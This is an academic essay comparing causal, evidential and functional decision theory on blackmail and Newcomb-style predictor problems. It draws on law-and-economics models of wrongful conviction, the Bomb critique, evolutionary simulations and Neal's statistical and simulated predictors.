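The economist I. P. L. Png published the standard model of how court errors affect deterrence in 1986. As presented in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence* (Garoupa and Rizzolli, 2012), a person commits a crime if the gain is larger than (1 − a − b) × h, where a and b are the probabilities of the two errors, acquitting a guilty person and convicting an innocent one, and h is the punishment. In the paper's example, the fine is $50 and the courts convict half of all offenders, so an offender expects to pay $25. If the courts never convict innocent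 people, the law deters anyone who would gain less than $25 from the crime. If they convict one innocent person in ten, an innocent person expects to pay $5, and the law deters only people who would gain less than $20. Acquitting another tenth of the offenders instead would also lower the threshold from $25 to $20.

*Accuracy in the Determination of Liability* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) uses the conventional model of law enforcement to study why society should want fewer legal errors. It also points out that these errors discourage people from useful activities that might expose them to a wrongful penalty. Someone who could avoid a predictor altogether would have a similar reason to do so. In the altered Counterfactual Blackmail, an agent whose policy is to pay loses $115 million on average, so it should be willing to spend up to that much to keep its source code from the researcher.

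Other economists dispute the claim that wrongful convictions always weaken deterrence. Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, distinguishes mistakes about what someone did from mistakes about who did it. A faulty speed camera may record a driver as speeding even when he obeys the limit, so he has less reason to obey it. But if the police misread number plates, a driver may get a fine for someone else's speeding whether or not he speeds himself. Because that risk is the same either way, it doesn't reduce his reason to obey the limit.

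Garoupa and Rizzolli reply that whenever a court convicts the wrong person, the real offender goes free. In their example, everyone faces a 0.1 risk of conviction for someone else's crime, but such errors also reduce an offender's chance of conviction for his own crime from 0.5 to 0.4. His total risk is still 0.5, compared with 0.1 for an innocent person, and the gain needed to make crime worthwhile is again $20.

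Their reply assumes that every such mistake saves an offender from conviction. Lando had considered a weaker version of this effect and thought it small. He calculated that ending wrongful convictions would raise an offender's chance of conviction by only three percentage points, even if there were one wrongful conviction for every ten crimes and 30% of those cases would otherwise have led to the real offender. The disagreement is therefore largely about how often the police would have found the real offender. Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, still found no consensus among economists on the question.

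Both positions fit the condition for predictors. If a threatener's muddled records lead him to punish an extra tenth of all compliers and an extra tenth of all resisters, b rises by 0.1 and a falls by 0.1, so their sum is unchanged, as in Lando's argument. If the records instead lead him to punish some compliers in place of resisters, both rates rise and the threat weakens.

The two kinds of error have equal effects only on people who care solely about how much money they can expect on average. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, showed that when people are averse to risk, wrongful convictions weaken deterrence more than wrongful acquittals do, because an innocent person has less money to pay the fine from than a thief who has kept the proceeds. They tested this on Italian students, who could each steal €10 from another participant and might then have to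 pay a €10 fine, so r was 1. Without errors, a thief could expect to end up where he started, and any error gave stealing a higher average payoff than not stealing.

When there were no errors, 29.2% of the students stole. This rose to 81.3% when half of all thieves escaped the fine, and to 86.5% when all thieves paid it and so did half of the students who hadn't stolen. In both cases stealing was worth €5 more on average than not stealing. The difference between the two kinds of error was only marginally significant, but a second study with new students found a larger difference, 75.0% against 91.7%. The difference disappeared when Rizzolli and Stanca adjusted the students' starting money so that the fine hurt innocent students and thieves equally.

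A victim of a predictor should make a similar adjustment. A complier whom the predictor misjudges loses both c and h. If paying c has left him with little, losing h may hurt him more than it would hurt a resister who kept her money. In that case, mistakes about compliers weaken the threat more than mistakes about resisters do, and complying is justified only at a higher accuracy than the formula gives.

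### Punishing a forecast instead of an act

Courts punish people for what they have done. Obeying the law therefore lowers a person's chance of punishment from 1 − a to b, and a CDT agent obeys if this reduction is worth more to it than the crime. When the punishment depends on a forecast that the victim can no longer affect, complying doesn't reduce the chance of punishment. The error rates still describe how often compliers and resisters are punished, but a CDT agent resists at any accuracy, just as it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

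The order of events isn't essential. Lewis argues that the prediction in Newcomb's problem could come during the choice or even after it, as long as the choice has no effect on it. But if a threatener waits to see whether the victim pays, and sometimes misreads the bank statement, he is punishing an act. CDT then recommends paying him if refusing raises the risk of punishment by enough.

A person may also be able to influence the prediction before it is made. Someone who knows that a predictor will examine him next week could start becoming a reliable complier today, which would cause his risk of punishment to fall. Neal insists that players in Newcomb's problem have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because earlier thinking might affect the prediction.

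An innocent person can also defend himself in court with evidence that he didn't commit the crime. A complier who is wrongly predicted to resist can't defend himself this way, because he may be punished before he has chosen. Complying afterwards would prove the predictor wrong, but the threatener would already have followed his rule of punishing people he expects to resist.

### Both thresholds together

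If people predicted to comply are threatened, refusing is justified only when the prediction's accuracy is above r/(1 + r), which rises towards 1 as the punishment grows. If people predicted to resist are punished, complying is justified only when the accuracy is above (1 + 1/r)/2, which falls towards a half as the punishment grows. The two thresholds are equal, at about 0.71, when r is about 2.4.

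If a predictor's accuracy lies between the two thresholds, the victim can choose a policy without knowing how the threatener uses the forecast. In this range, resisting is better under both structures when r is below 2.4, and complying is better under both when r is above 2.4. With a punishment a thousand times as bad as complying, the range runs from just above 50% to about 99.9%. Above both thresholds, the victim should resist if the threatener threatens predicted compliers and comply if the threatener punishes predicted resisters. The table assumes equal error rates and a threatener who always carries out the punishment.

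| Punishment ratio (r) | Threat to predicted compliers: refusing is better above | Punishment of predicted resisters: complying is better above | Better policy under both structures between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.600 | 0.833 | resist |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.550 | comply |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.5005 | comply |

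## Why decision theories disagree at the same accuracy

Suppose a predictor is right 99.95% of the time and the punishment is 1,000 times as bad as complying. This accuracy is above both thresholds, so it is better to refuse a blackmailer who threatens only predicted compliers, and to comply with someone who punishes predicted resisters. FDT recommends both of these policies. CDT recommends paying the blackmailer and resisting the other threatener, while EDT recommends complying with both. If the accuracy falls to 99%, paying the blackmailer becomes the better policy and all three theories recommend it, but CDT still recommends resisting the other threatener.

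Given the same error rates and punishment ratio, EDT, CDT and FDT can still disagree because they differ on what an agent should hold fixed while it imagines each act. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes all three as versions of one calculation, in which the agent imagines a world for each act and works out the average result in that world. An EDT agent changes everything that correlates with the act, a CDT agent changes only the act and its effects, and an FDT agent also changes whatever depends on its decision procedure, such as a good forecast of it.

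### After the demand has arrived

When a blackmailer threatens only predicted compliers, a victim who receives the demand can infer that the blackmailer predicted compliance. A CDT agent can't change that prediction by refusing. If punishment is certain after a refusal, the agent chooses between losing c and losing h, so it complies if r is above 1.

An EDT agent also pays. In Newcomb's problem it treats its act as evidence about a forecast it can't see, but here it already knows the forecast. Refusing would show that the blackmailer had misjudged it, but it wouldn't reduce the punishment. The blackmailer's error rates therefore don't affect its choice. In Mechanical Blackmail, both agents pay $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000, whether the blackmailer is right 51% of the time or 99.9999%.

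An FDT agent doesn't treat the arrival of the demand as fixed, so it applies the policy condition even after receiving the demand. It pays only if r is above (1 − b)/a.

### When the prediction is fixed but unseen

Someone who faces punishment as a predicted resister has to choose without knowing the forecast. Let m be the probability, in a CDT agent's opinion, that the predictor expected it to resist. The agent expects to lose c + m × h if it complies and m × h if it resists. The difference is c whatever m is, so the agent resists at every accuracy and every punishment ratio. (Its answer could change if it thought that it might itself be the predictor's simulation.)

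For an EDT agent, m is b if the agent complies and 1 − a if it resists, which gives the policy condition, 1 − a − b > 1/r. An FDT agent uses the same two probabilities because the forecast depends on what the agent's decision procedure recommends. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, both agents expect $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking two.

EDT and FDT agree here only if the predictor bases her forecast on how the agent makes decisions. If she bases it on a statistical clue such as nationality, an FDT agent may treat the forecast as fixed, as a CDT agent does.

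### When the forecast is visible

An EDT agent stops complying if it can see the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss Gary Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which the player can see into both boxes. The predictor puts $1 million in one box only if she expects the player to leave the $1,000 in the other on seeing both boxes full. A player who sees both full gets $1,000 more by taking both, so CDT and EDT recommend taking both, while FDT recommends leaving the $1,000.

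Derek Parfit's hitchhiker puzzle has the same structure. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift to town in return for $1,000 from a cash machine there. She can't enforce the deal, but she is good at detecting lies, and she drives away if she thinks the hitchhiker won't pay. Once in town, a CDT or EDT agent has nothing to gain by paying, so a driver who predicts this leaves it in the desert. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) calculates the average losses when the driver is right 70% of the time and death counts as a loss of $1,000,000. A hitchhiker who would pay loses $300,700 on average, and one who wouldn't loses $700,000.

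The threshold is slightly lower than in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem. A complier pays c only if she sees that she has escaped punishment, since paying is pointless once the harm is done. Her average loss is (1 − b) × c + b × h, and a resister's is still (1 − a) × h. With equal error rates, complying is the better policy when

p > r/(2r − 1),

which is about 0.50025 when r is 1,000. An FDT agent complies above this accuracy, while CDT and EDT agents never comply.

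An EDT agent would therefore pay not to see into the boxes. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the agent wins $11,000 on average when it can see into them. If it wears a blindfold and the predictor knows that it will, it wins $990,000 on average, so the blindfold is worth $979,000. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT, because they think a rational agent should never expect new information to make it worse off.

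### XOR Blackmail

EDT can also recommend the worse policy when the agent can't see what it most wants to know. XOR Blackmail, another puzzle from Soares and Fallenstein, is named after the logical operation "exclusive or", which requires exactly one of two statements to be true.

A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how the homeowner would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. According to the letter, the predictor has sent it only because either the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she will refuse. Should she pay?

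Yudkowsky and Soares assume the predictor never errs and leave the fallible version as an exercise. Suppose the predictor is right with probability p about both payers and refusers, and let t be the probability, before any letter arrives, that there are termites. The predictor sends the letter if there are no termites and she expects payment, or if there are termites and she expects a refusal.

A homeowner who would pay then gets the letter with probability p if her house is sound, and with probability 1 − p if it has termites. For one who would refuse, the two probabilities are the other way round. By Bayes' rule, the chance of termites given the letter is

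t(1 − p) / [t(1 − p) + (1 − t)p] if she pays, and

tp / [tp + (1 − t)(1 − p)] if she refuses.

When t is one half, these simplify to 1 − p and p. An EDT agent expects to lose $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000 if it pays and p × $1,000,000 if it refuses, so it pays if p is above 0.5005, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. At 99% accuracy, the expected loss is $11,000 for paying and $990,000 for refusing.

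Comparing the policies by average cost gives the opposite answer. The house has termites with probability t under either policy. A homeowner whose policy is to pay also loses $1,000 whenever the letter comes, which happens with probability (1 − t)p + t(1 − p), where p is the predictor's accuracy. When t is one half, the letter comes half the time at any accuracy, so paying adds $500 to the average cost. Refusing is the better policy whether the predictor is perfect or only guessing.

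Paying is even more expensive when termites are rare. If 1% of houses have them and the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that pays whenever it gets the letter will get it about 98% of the time and lose about $980 on average. An EDT agent still pays, because once it has the letter, its chance of having termites is 50% if it refuses and about 0.01% if it pays. Before the letter arrives, the same agent would pay to commit itself to refusing.

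CDT recommends refusing because sending money can't remove termites. FDT also recommends refusing, because the agent's procedure affects whether the letter comes but not whether the house has termites.

Defenders of EDT answer some puzzles of this kind with the tickle defence, which holds that an agent that already knows its own inclinations learns nothing from its act. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this doesn't help in XOR Blackmail, where an EDT agent pays even if it knows itself perfectly. An infallible predictor's letter is true, so refusing would still prove that the house had termites. The defence may work better against a fallible predictor who reads the agent's inclinations and makes random mistakes. An agent that knew those inclinations might then learn nothing about the house from its act, and it would refuse.

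Despite its name, XOR Blackmail involves no threat. The predictor didn't put the termites there, won't remove them for $1,000 and does nothing to people who refuse. A real threat requires that paying make the harm less likely, but here paying has no effect on it. The predictor relies instead on a reader who treats her own payment as evidence that her house is sound.

In XOR Blackmail, the forecast only determines who gets a letter, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect which policy is better. When a threatener punishes predicted resisters, the forecast leads to the harm, so a policy that changes the forecast changes the chance of harm. If the prior probability of termites is one half, an EDT agent uses the same condition to decide whether to comply in both cases, because it responds to the correlation and ignores what produces it.

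The table gives the verdicts for equal error rates, assuming that refusing a demand always leads to punishment. In the last row, r is the termite damage divided by the payment.

| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to predicted compliers, demand received | comply if r > 1 | comply if r > 1 | comply if p < r/(1 + r) |
| Punishment of predicted resisters, forecast unseen | resist | comply if p > (1 + 1/r)/2 | comply if p > (1 + 1/r)/2 |
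| Punishment of predicted resisters, victim sees that she has escaped it | resist | resist | comply if p > r/(2r − 1) |
| XOR Blackmail, termites as likely as not | refuse | pay if p > (1 + 1/r)/2 | refuse |

### Bomb and guaranteed payoffs

FDT recommends the better policy in every row, but following it can mean accepting a huge loss that the agent could still avoid. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill designed a case called Bomb to show how strange this is.

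A person must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn him to death if he takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor predicted his choice by simulating him. She put the bomb in the left box if she predicted he would take the right one, and otherwise left both boxes empty. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying she expected him to take the right box. He is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so his choice can't affect his reputation or later predictions.

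Bomb is a threat against people who are predicted to comply. Complying means taking the right box, which costs $100, and the predictor puts a bomb in the left box only if she expects the agent to comply. CDT and EDT recommend the right box. Because the predictor errs only about once in 10^24 cases, FDT recommends the left box unless burning to death is more than about 10^24 times as bad as losing $100. If the agent valued his life at a trillion dollars, that ratio, r, would be only 10^10, and a policy of taking the left box would cost him a trillionth of a dollar on average.

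MacAskill argues that FDT's advice violates the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain of the situation and of what each act would bring should choose the act with the best result. The person can see the bomb and knows the price of avoiding it, so he has no probabilities to weigh. MacAskill thinks that a very similar principle holds for people who are nearly certain, which would meet the objection that nobody is ever completely certain of such things.

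The principle also rules out refusing in Mechanical Blackmail after the letter has arrived, and leaving $1,000 in a transparent box. It doesn't apply to the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, in which the player can't see whether the million is there, or to a threat that may be a bluff. CDT and EDT agents both obey it, because an agent who already knows everything that matters to it can't learn more about those things from its own act.

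MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated person saw, and a commenter on his essay points out that this matters. If the simulated person saw no bomb, the predictor was forecasting what the real person would do without one. How the real person responds to a visible bomb then has no bearing on the forecast, and even updateless decision theory recommends the right-hand box. MacAskill's objection therefore works only if the simulated person also saw a bomb.

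### The one-dollar blackmailer

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* gives an example closer to ordinary life. A man has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it became public, and he can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and the victim is certain he will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks the victim would be insane not to pay. The victim is already being blackmailed, so he can no longer avoid it.

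Whether FDT recommends refusing depends on how accurate the "extremely reliable" blackmailer is. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, then r is a million, and refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from fewer than about one refuser in a million. An FDT agent would therefore pay a blackmailer who was right 99.99% of the time. Schwarz can avoid this reply by making the blackmailer more accurate, but then the benefit of refusing is tiny. A policy of paying never costs more than $1 on average, so a policy of refusing can't save more than that, and the victim would be accepting certain ruin for a policy worth less than $1.

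Schwarz admits that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their judgement from premises the other side would accept. He also disputes their claim that FDT agents do better, because the answer depends on which agents we compare. In Yudkowsky and Soares's fallible version of Mechanical Blackmail, agents that refuse lose $100 less on average than agents that pay. But among agents that have received the letter, those that refuse lose $1,000,000 each and those that pay lose $1,000 each.

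### Judging a policy or an act

Supporters of FDT reply that we should judge a policy by its average result, calculated before the agent observes anything. Abram Demski, who defends FDT in the comments on MacAskill's essay, points out that Bomb includes the predictor's failure rate, which implies that other outcomes were possible. Someone who would take the left box has only a one in a trillion trillion chance of finding a bomb in it. Demski compares objecting to the policy because of that one case to a gambler complaining about losing a bet at those odds. He also thinks that anyone who poses a decision problem should specify how people come to be in it, so that we can judge a policy by everything that might happen to them.

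The comparison with gambling leaves out that a gambler can't withdraw the bet after the dice have fallen, whereas the person in Bomb can still take the right box for $100. Demski has shown that taking the left box is the better policy. MacAskill could accept that, but Demski still has to explain why someone looking at the bomb should follow that policy.

MacAskill objects that judging by earlier probabilities would sometimes mean ignoring what we have learned. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. Judging by his earlier expectations would favour avocado, yet he should obviously choose hummus. Demski replies that a policy can depend on what the agent learns. Even by his earlier expectations, the best policy was to taste both and choose whichever he preferred, so he should eat the hummus. The policy view departs from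 ordinary advice only when someone else's forecast depends on how the agent would respond to what it learns.

MacAskill judges dispositions and acts separately. A disposition to refuse blackmail can be the best one to have, even though refusing is the wrong act when a demand arrives. He makes a similar point about morality, that someone who keeps promises without calculating the consequences may do more good than someone who calculates every time. He rejects the phrase "rational irrationality" for this, because "rational" applies to the disposition and "irrational" to the act.

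This lets a CDT agent accept every average that supporters of FDT calculate, but CDT then recommends acquiring a disposition to perform acts that it counts as irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a correct theory should recommend its own use. They report that some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept the inconsistency and consider it rational. MacAskill doesn't expect any of the three theories to be the best procedure for an agent, because the best procedure would depend on the agent's computing power and the world it lived in.

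### FDT as advice about commitment

Since both sides agree that committing in advance can be beneficial, FDT's advice may be best read as advice about commitments. An agent can then use the threshold r/(1 + r) to decide when to bind itself to refusing, before a blackmailer has studied it. Both CDT and EDT agents can accept that advice. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that if it is rational to make a commitment, it is also rational to behave as though one had made it. Topper calls this costless commitment, and adds that it works better the more accurately the other side can predict the agent.

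CDT and FDT give different advice when the commitment comes too late to affect the prediction. Suppose the researcher in Counterfactual Blackmail copies an agent's source code on Monday, and the agent first gets a chance to bind itself on Tuesday. Under CDT, the commitment is worthless because it can't change the copy, and the agent should pay if the message arrives. An FDT agent refuses to pay because it treats the forecast made from Monday's copy as depending on its current choice.

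In the comments on MacAskill's essay, one reader observed that even a selfish person in Bomb would want to bind himself to taking the left box before he opened his eyes. Another replied that the person in Bomb hadn't bound himself, so he could still rationally take the right box, and the first reader agreed. If FDT is only advice about commitments, it doesn't apply to his choice once he has seen the bomb.

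FDT can also recommend an act that the agent could not make worthwhile by committing to it. In an example from Schwarz, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended childlessness, the man would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having children. Committing to have children can't protect his existence, because his father made his choice long ago.

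Schwarz suggests changing an agent's desires instead of its decision theory. A proud CDT agent that hates giving in will refuse a blackmailer after the demand has arrived, because pride raises c. When r is 1,000, the humiliation of paying would have to feel as bad as losing more than $999,000. Because its pride doesn't depend on the blackmailer's accuracy, such an agent also refuses a blackmailer who is right only 60% of the time, although in money alone it would do far better to pay.

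### Topper's evolutionary model

Schwarz asks whether evolution should have favoured people who make choices that CDT calls irrational. Topper studied a version of this question by simulating populations of FDT and CDT agents. In every generation, the program copied 1% of the agents, removed 1%, and gave 0.1% a new type at random. Agents with higher average winnings were more likely to be copied and less likely to be removed. Topper left out EDT because few decision theorists support it.

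One simulation used the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with a large prize of 10,000, a small prize of 1,000 and a predictor that was right 99% of the time. It began with 3,000 agents, half FDT and half CDT, and ran for 100 generations of 100 rounds each. FDT agents quickly took over. By Topper's formulas, they won an average of 9,910 per round, compared with 1,100 for CDT agents. FDT agents also took over within 200 generations in a population that began with only CDT agents, after mutation introduced some FDT agents.

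Topper then ran six simulations with random prizes and a random accuracy between 0.5 and 1. FDT agents quickly took over in three of them, and the lowest accuracy among those three was 0.689. In the transparent game, an FDT agent takes both boxes when the predictor isn't accurate enough for the size of the prizes, so it behaves exactly like a CDT agent and has no advantage. With random prizes and accuracies, one-boxing should be the better policy in roughly three cases out of five, so three wins in six runs roughly matches the formula.

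Topper also varied accuracy in a prisoners' dilemma, with 10,000 agents divided equally among FDT agents, CDT agents (who always betrayed) and agents who always cooperated. Each player received a signal about the other's type. When the signal was right 90% of the time, FDT agents cooperated only with players who seemed to be FDT agents. In the first generation they averaged 6.8 points, compared with 6.1 for CDT agents and 3.1 for agents who always cooperated. At 60% accuracy or below, FDT agents always betrayed and did no better than CDT agents. They began to take over at about 65%. When CDT agents began as a large majority, FDT agents overtook them only if mutation kept adding new FDT agents.

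In Topper's third simulation, players had to guess two-thirds of the average guess, and there was no predictor whose accuracy he could vary. The population settled at about 78% FDT agents and 22% CDT agents. Topper programmed CDT agents to ignore one another when estimating the average, and admits that this was a rather shallow model. He thinks the simplification helped CDT agents once the agents that guessed at random had died out, because both types then guessed zero and did equally well.

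Topper hoped such simulations would help settle what it means to be rational. But MacAskill and Schwarz can accept the results about which agents win more on average and still deny that refusing is the right act. The simulations also can't test Schwarz's alternative, because their agents couldn't evolve pride or concern for others.

None of the three games involved a threat. In a version of Mechanical Blackmail with the original sums, the FDT agents would refuse only if the blackmailer was right more than 99.9% of the time. At any lower accuracy they would pay, as CDT agents do, and selection would favour neither type.

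## How the predictor gets its accuracy

Suppose two researchers each demand $100 million from artificial agents, as in Counterfactual Blackmail. Each correctly predicts the choices of 90% of the agents that would pay and 90% of those that would refuse. The first runs a copy of an agent's source code, shows the copy her demand and records its response, but she misreads one result in ten. The second can't get the code, so she looks up who built the agent. Half of all agents come from developer A, and 90% of those pay. The other half come from developer B, and 90% of those refuse. So she predicts that every agent from A will pay and every agent from B will refuse.

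If an agent facing the first researcher changes its policy, its copy's behavior changes too. Refusing is still the better policy if she threatens only agents she expects to pay, and paying is still better if she punishes agents she expects to refuse.

An agent can't change the second researcher's forecast by changing its policy. If she threatens only predicted payers, an agent from A gets the demand whatever its policy is, so it loses $150 million by refusing and $100 million by paying. If she punishes predicted refusers, agents from A avoid the crash and agents from B suffer it, whatever they do, so paying adds $100 million to an agent's losses. The best policies against her are the reverse of those against the first researcher, although both researchers are right equally often.

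The formulas for a policy's average cost require the error rates an agent would face if it adopted that policy. The first researcher's overall record gives these rates, but the second's does not, because an agent from A that switches to refusing faces a missed resister rate of 100%, not 10%.

### Calculators and lesions

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference by comparing Newcomb's problem with the smoking lesion problem. In the lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000, so the stakes are the same as in Newcomb's problem. In both problems, the agent's act has no effect on whether it gets the larger benefit.

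A CDT agent smokes and takes both boxes. An agent following the standard version of EDT abstains and takes one box. An FDT agent smokes and takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares justify the FDT agent's choices with the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other almost certainly will too, because both are computing the same sum. Similarly, a predictor with an accurate model of an agent computes the same answer that the agent will later compute. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link subjunctive dependence. The two calculators might also both be pink, but if one had been green, the other would still be pink. The correlation between smoking and cancer is like the matching colors, so an FDT agent doesn't imagine that abstaining would improve its health.

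Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the prediction's dependence on the agent's policy without removing it. A success rate alone doesn't show how strong that dependence is. Suppose the second researcher reads the code of one agent in five, without error, and relies on the developer's name for the rest. She is then right 92% of the time. If all her accuracy came from reading code, changing policy would change an agent's chance of punishment by 84 percentage points, but here it changes it by only 20. If she punishes the agents she predicts will resist, complying is therefore the better policy only if r is above 5. The threshold would be 1.19 if all her accuracy came from reading code.

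Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a test that a follower of CDT can accept. Before the prediction, a CDT agent would bind itself to take one box, but it would see no point in binding itself not to smoke. By this test, the second researcher is like the lesion, because a commitment can't affect her prediction unless she hears about it. The distinction is less clear if most of A's agents run the same decision procedure. Their past behaviour is then like the output of many calculators working on the same sum, and an FDT agent would treat a forecast based on it as partly dependent on its own choice.

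### Neal's statistical predictor

Neal describes a predictor who could work with present-day methods, in reply to Ahmed's claim that Newcomb's problem is science fiction that no real person would ever face. The predictor sorts people into categories and estimates what share of each category takes one box. Four yes-or-no facts are enough to create sixteen categories. For example, the predictor could use whether someone was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall, and has a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres.

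People's answers to hypothetical questions are unreliable, so the predictor collects his data by deception. He tells a sample of people that someone who can predict their choices with a certain accuracy has already filled the boxes, perhaps bribes others to vouch for it, and watches what they take. If the data don't let him predict that accurately, he tries again with a lower figure until he finds one he can achieve.

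In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the rest belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor expects everyone to act like the majority of their group, he correctly predicts 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. Neal's version of the problem requires equal accuracy for both. The predictor achieves this by predicting that everyone in the small group and a random 13.9% of the large group will take one box, which makes him correct for 77.0% of each.

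Neal also discusses an experiment that the psychologists Shafir and Tversky published in 1992. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and 65% of them took one box. There was no such program, but they found afterwards that a simple rule applied to those answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose and tested the rule on the same 40 people. But the larger prize was about 12.5 times the smaller, so 54% accuracy would have been enough for EDT to favour taking one box.

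### Why Neal takes both boxes

Neal would take both boxes against this predictor. He starts from the smoking lesion, where he knows of nobody who thinks the agent should abstain. Defenders of EDT can agree by using the tickle defence, which says that a smoker's craving is already evidence that she has the lesion, so her choice to smoke adds none. Neal changes the case to block this defence. Everyone now craves cigarettes, and the lesion instead makes people more likely to use a decision rule that recommends smoking. An agent's craving is no longer evidence about the lesion, but her decision is. Neal would still smoke, because smoking doesn't cause the lesion.

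He then describes an impersonal version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor makes one forecast for a whole population. He puts the million in everybody's closed box if most people would take one box, and in nobody's if most would take both. Players know that 80% of people make the same choice, but not which one. A player who has no idea which it is and thinks she is typical should be 80% confident that the majority chooses as she does. EDT therefore recommends taking one box. Yet people who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than people who take one, because either everyone's closed box contains the million or no one's does.

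For the ordinary problem, Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, diet and reading. A predictor is right 80% of the time, perhaps because he has seen the church membership lists, the library records or everybody's bowling scores. Neal thinks that a player who knew exactly how these facts were connected with her choice would see that she should take both boxes, whatever the connection was. Neal concludes that she should also take both when she doesn't know the connection.

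Ahmed rejects that kind of inference. A player's choice is evidence about the box only until she learns what connects her choice with the forecast. He thinks the situations before and after she learns this are different problems and can have different answers. Neal replies that an EDT agent would then pay to find out whether it had the altered lesion and smoke regardless of the answer, which Neal considers clearly irrational.

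The impersonal version supports Neal better than the town does, because in it two-boxers are richer in every population. In the town, one-boxers are richer on average, and Neal has to argue that this is because of who they are, not what they chose. The second researcher's forecasts do depend on who the agents are, since paying doesn't change whether an agent is from B.

### What near-perfect accuracy requires

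Neal doesn't think that a predictor could reach an accuracy of, say, 99.99% by sorting people into categories. A player's choice might depend on whether she remembers something or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation, and the predictor can't work that out from data about similar people. It would have to measure her brain in great detail and simulate both her thoughts and the room she is in.

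Neal isn't sure that a human being can be copied accurately enough to predict their choices, even in principle. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy. A rougher copy might work for many people, but for others a tiny inaccuracy could lead the copy to choose differently. An AI system on an ordinary digital computer is much easier to predict. If its surroundings are also artificial, a predictor can forecast its choice perfectly by running an exact duplicate on a faster computer. Neal leaves open whether such a system should choose as a human should.

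He assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would be conscious. A player who knows how the predictor works then can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation. If she is the original, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the original's box. Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half, so taking one box is better by

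0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500,

and CDT recommends it. The result is the same however often the simulation and the original agree, because CDT counts only what each choice would cause. EDT recommends one box too.

Neal uses this result against EDT. Taking one box is most attractive when the predictor is nearly perfect, but if only a simulation can be that accurate, a player who follows CDT will also take one box.

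The argument requires the simulation to care about the original. The predictor will presumably switch the simulation off once it has chosen, so a simulation that cared only about itself would have nothing to gain from either choice. The player should then decide as if she were the original, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in a being whose thoughts are almost identical to the original's and who can't rule out being the original. He adds that people change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about her present self would have no reason to care about her own future. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study AI agents that can simulate one another and simply assume that a simulated agent cares only about its effects on the real world. That assumption is more natural for a program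 whose goal concerns the real world than for a person who has just learned that she may be a simulation about to be switched off.

CDT and FDT now recommend the same choice for different reasons, but they disagree again if the predictor uses less than a full simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor's model to be a mental picture or notes on scratch paper. An FDT agent takes one box if the notes are accurate enough. A CDT agent takes both, because she knows she is not a set of notes. Neal would say the same about a detailed but unconscious simulation, since a conscious player would know that she wasn't it.

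Any clue that distinguishes the simulation from reality also undermines the argument. In a simple version of the set-up that Kovarik and colleagues study, two agents watch a simulation of themselves playing the prisoners' dilemma and then play it for real. The simulated agents had no simulation to watch, so agents that have watched one know they are real, and they betray each other.

Kovarik and colleagues solve this by letting the simulated agents watch simulations too. At each level, the device has a small chance, such as 1%, of not running another simulation, so the chain eventually ends. At 1%, there are on average 99 simulated pairs of agents for every real pair, and mutual cooperation can be stable. But the device can also support extortion. One agent could threaten to betray the other from then on unless the other lets itself be exploited whenever the number of simulations it has seen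 is a multiple of ten.

### Three unreliable simulations

If one simulation is unreliable, a predictor might run several and use the majority result. Neal considers a case with three simulations, where the player may choose at random and each simulation chooses independently with the same probabilities. If the player takes one box with probability x, at least two of the three simulations take one box with probability 3x²(1 − x) + x³. The player's average winnings are $1,000,000 times that probability, plus $1,000 × (1 − x).

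The average is highest when x is about 0.999833, which means taking both boxes about one time in 6,000. The player then wins $1,000,000.08 on average, eight cents more than by always taking one box. If only one simulation takes both boxes, the other two outvote it and the prediction doesn't change.

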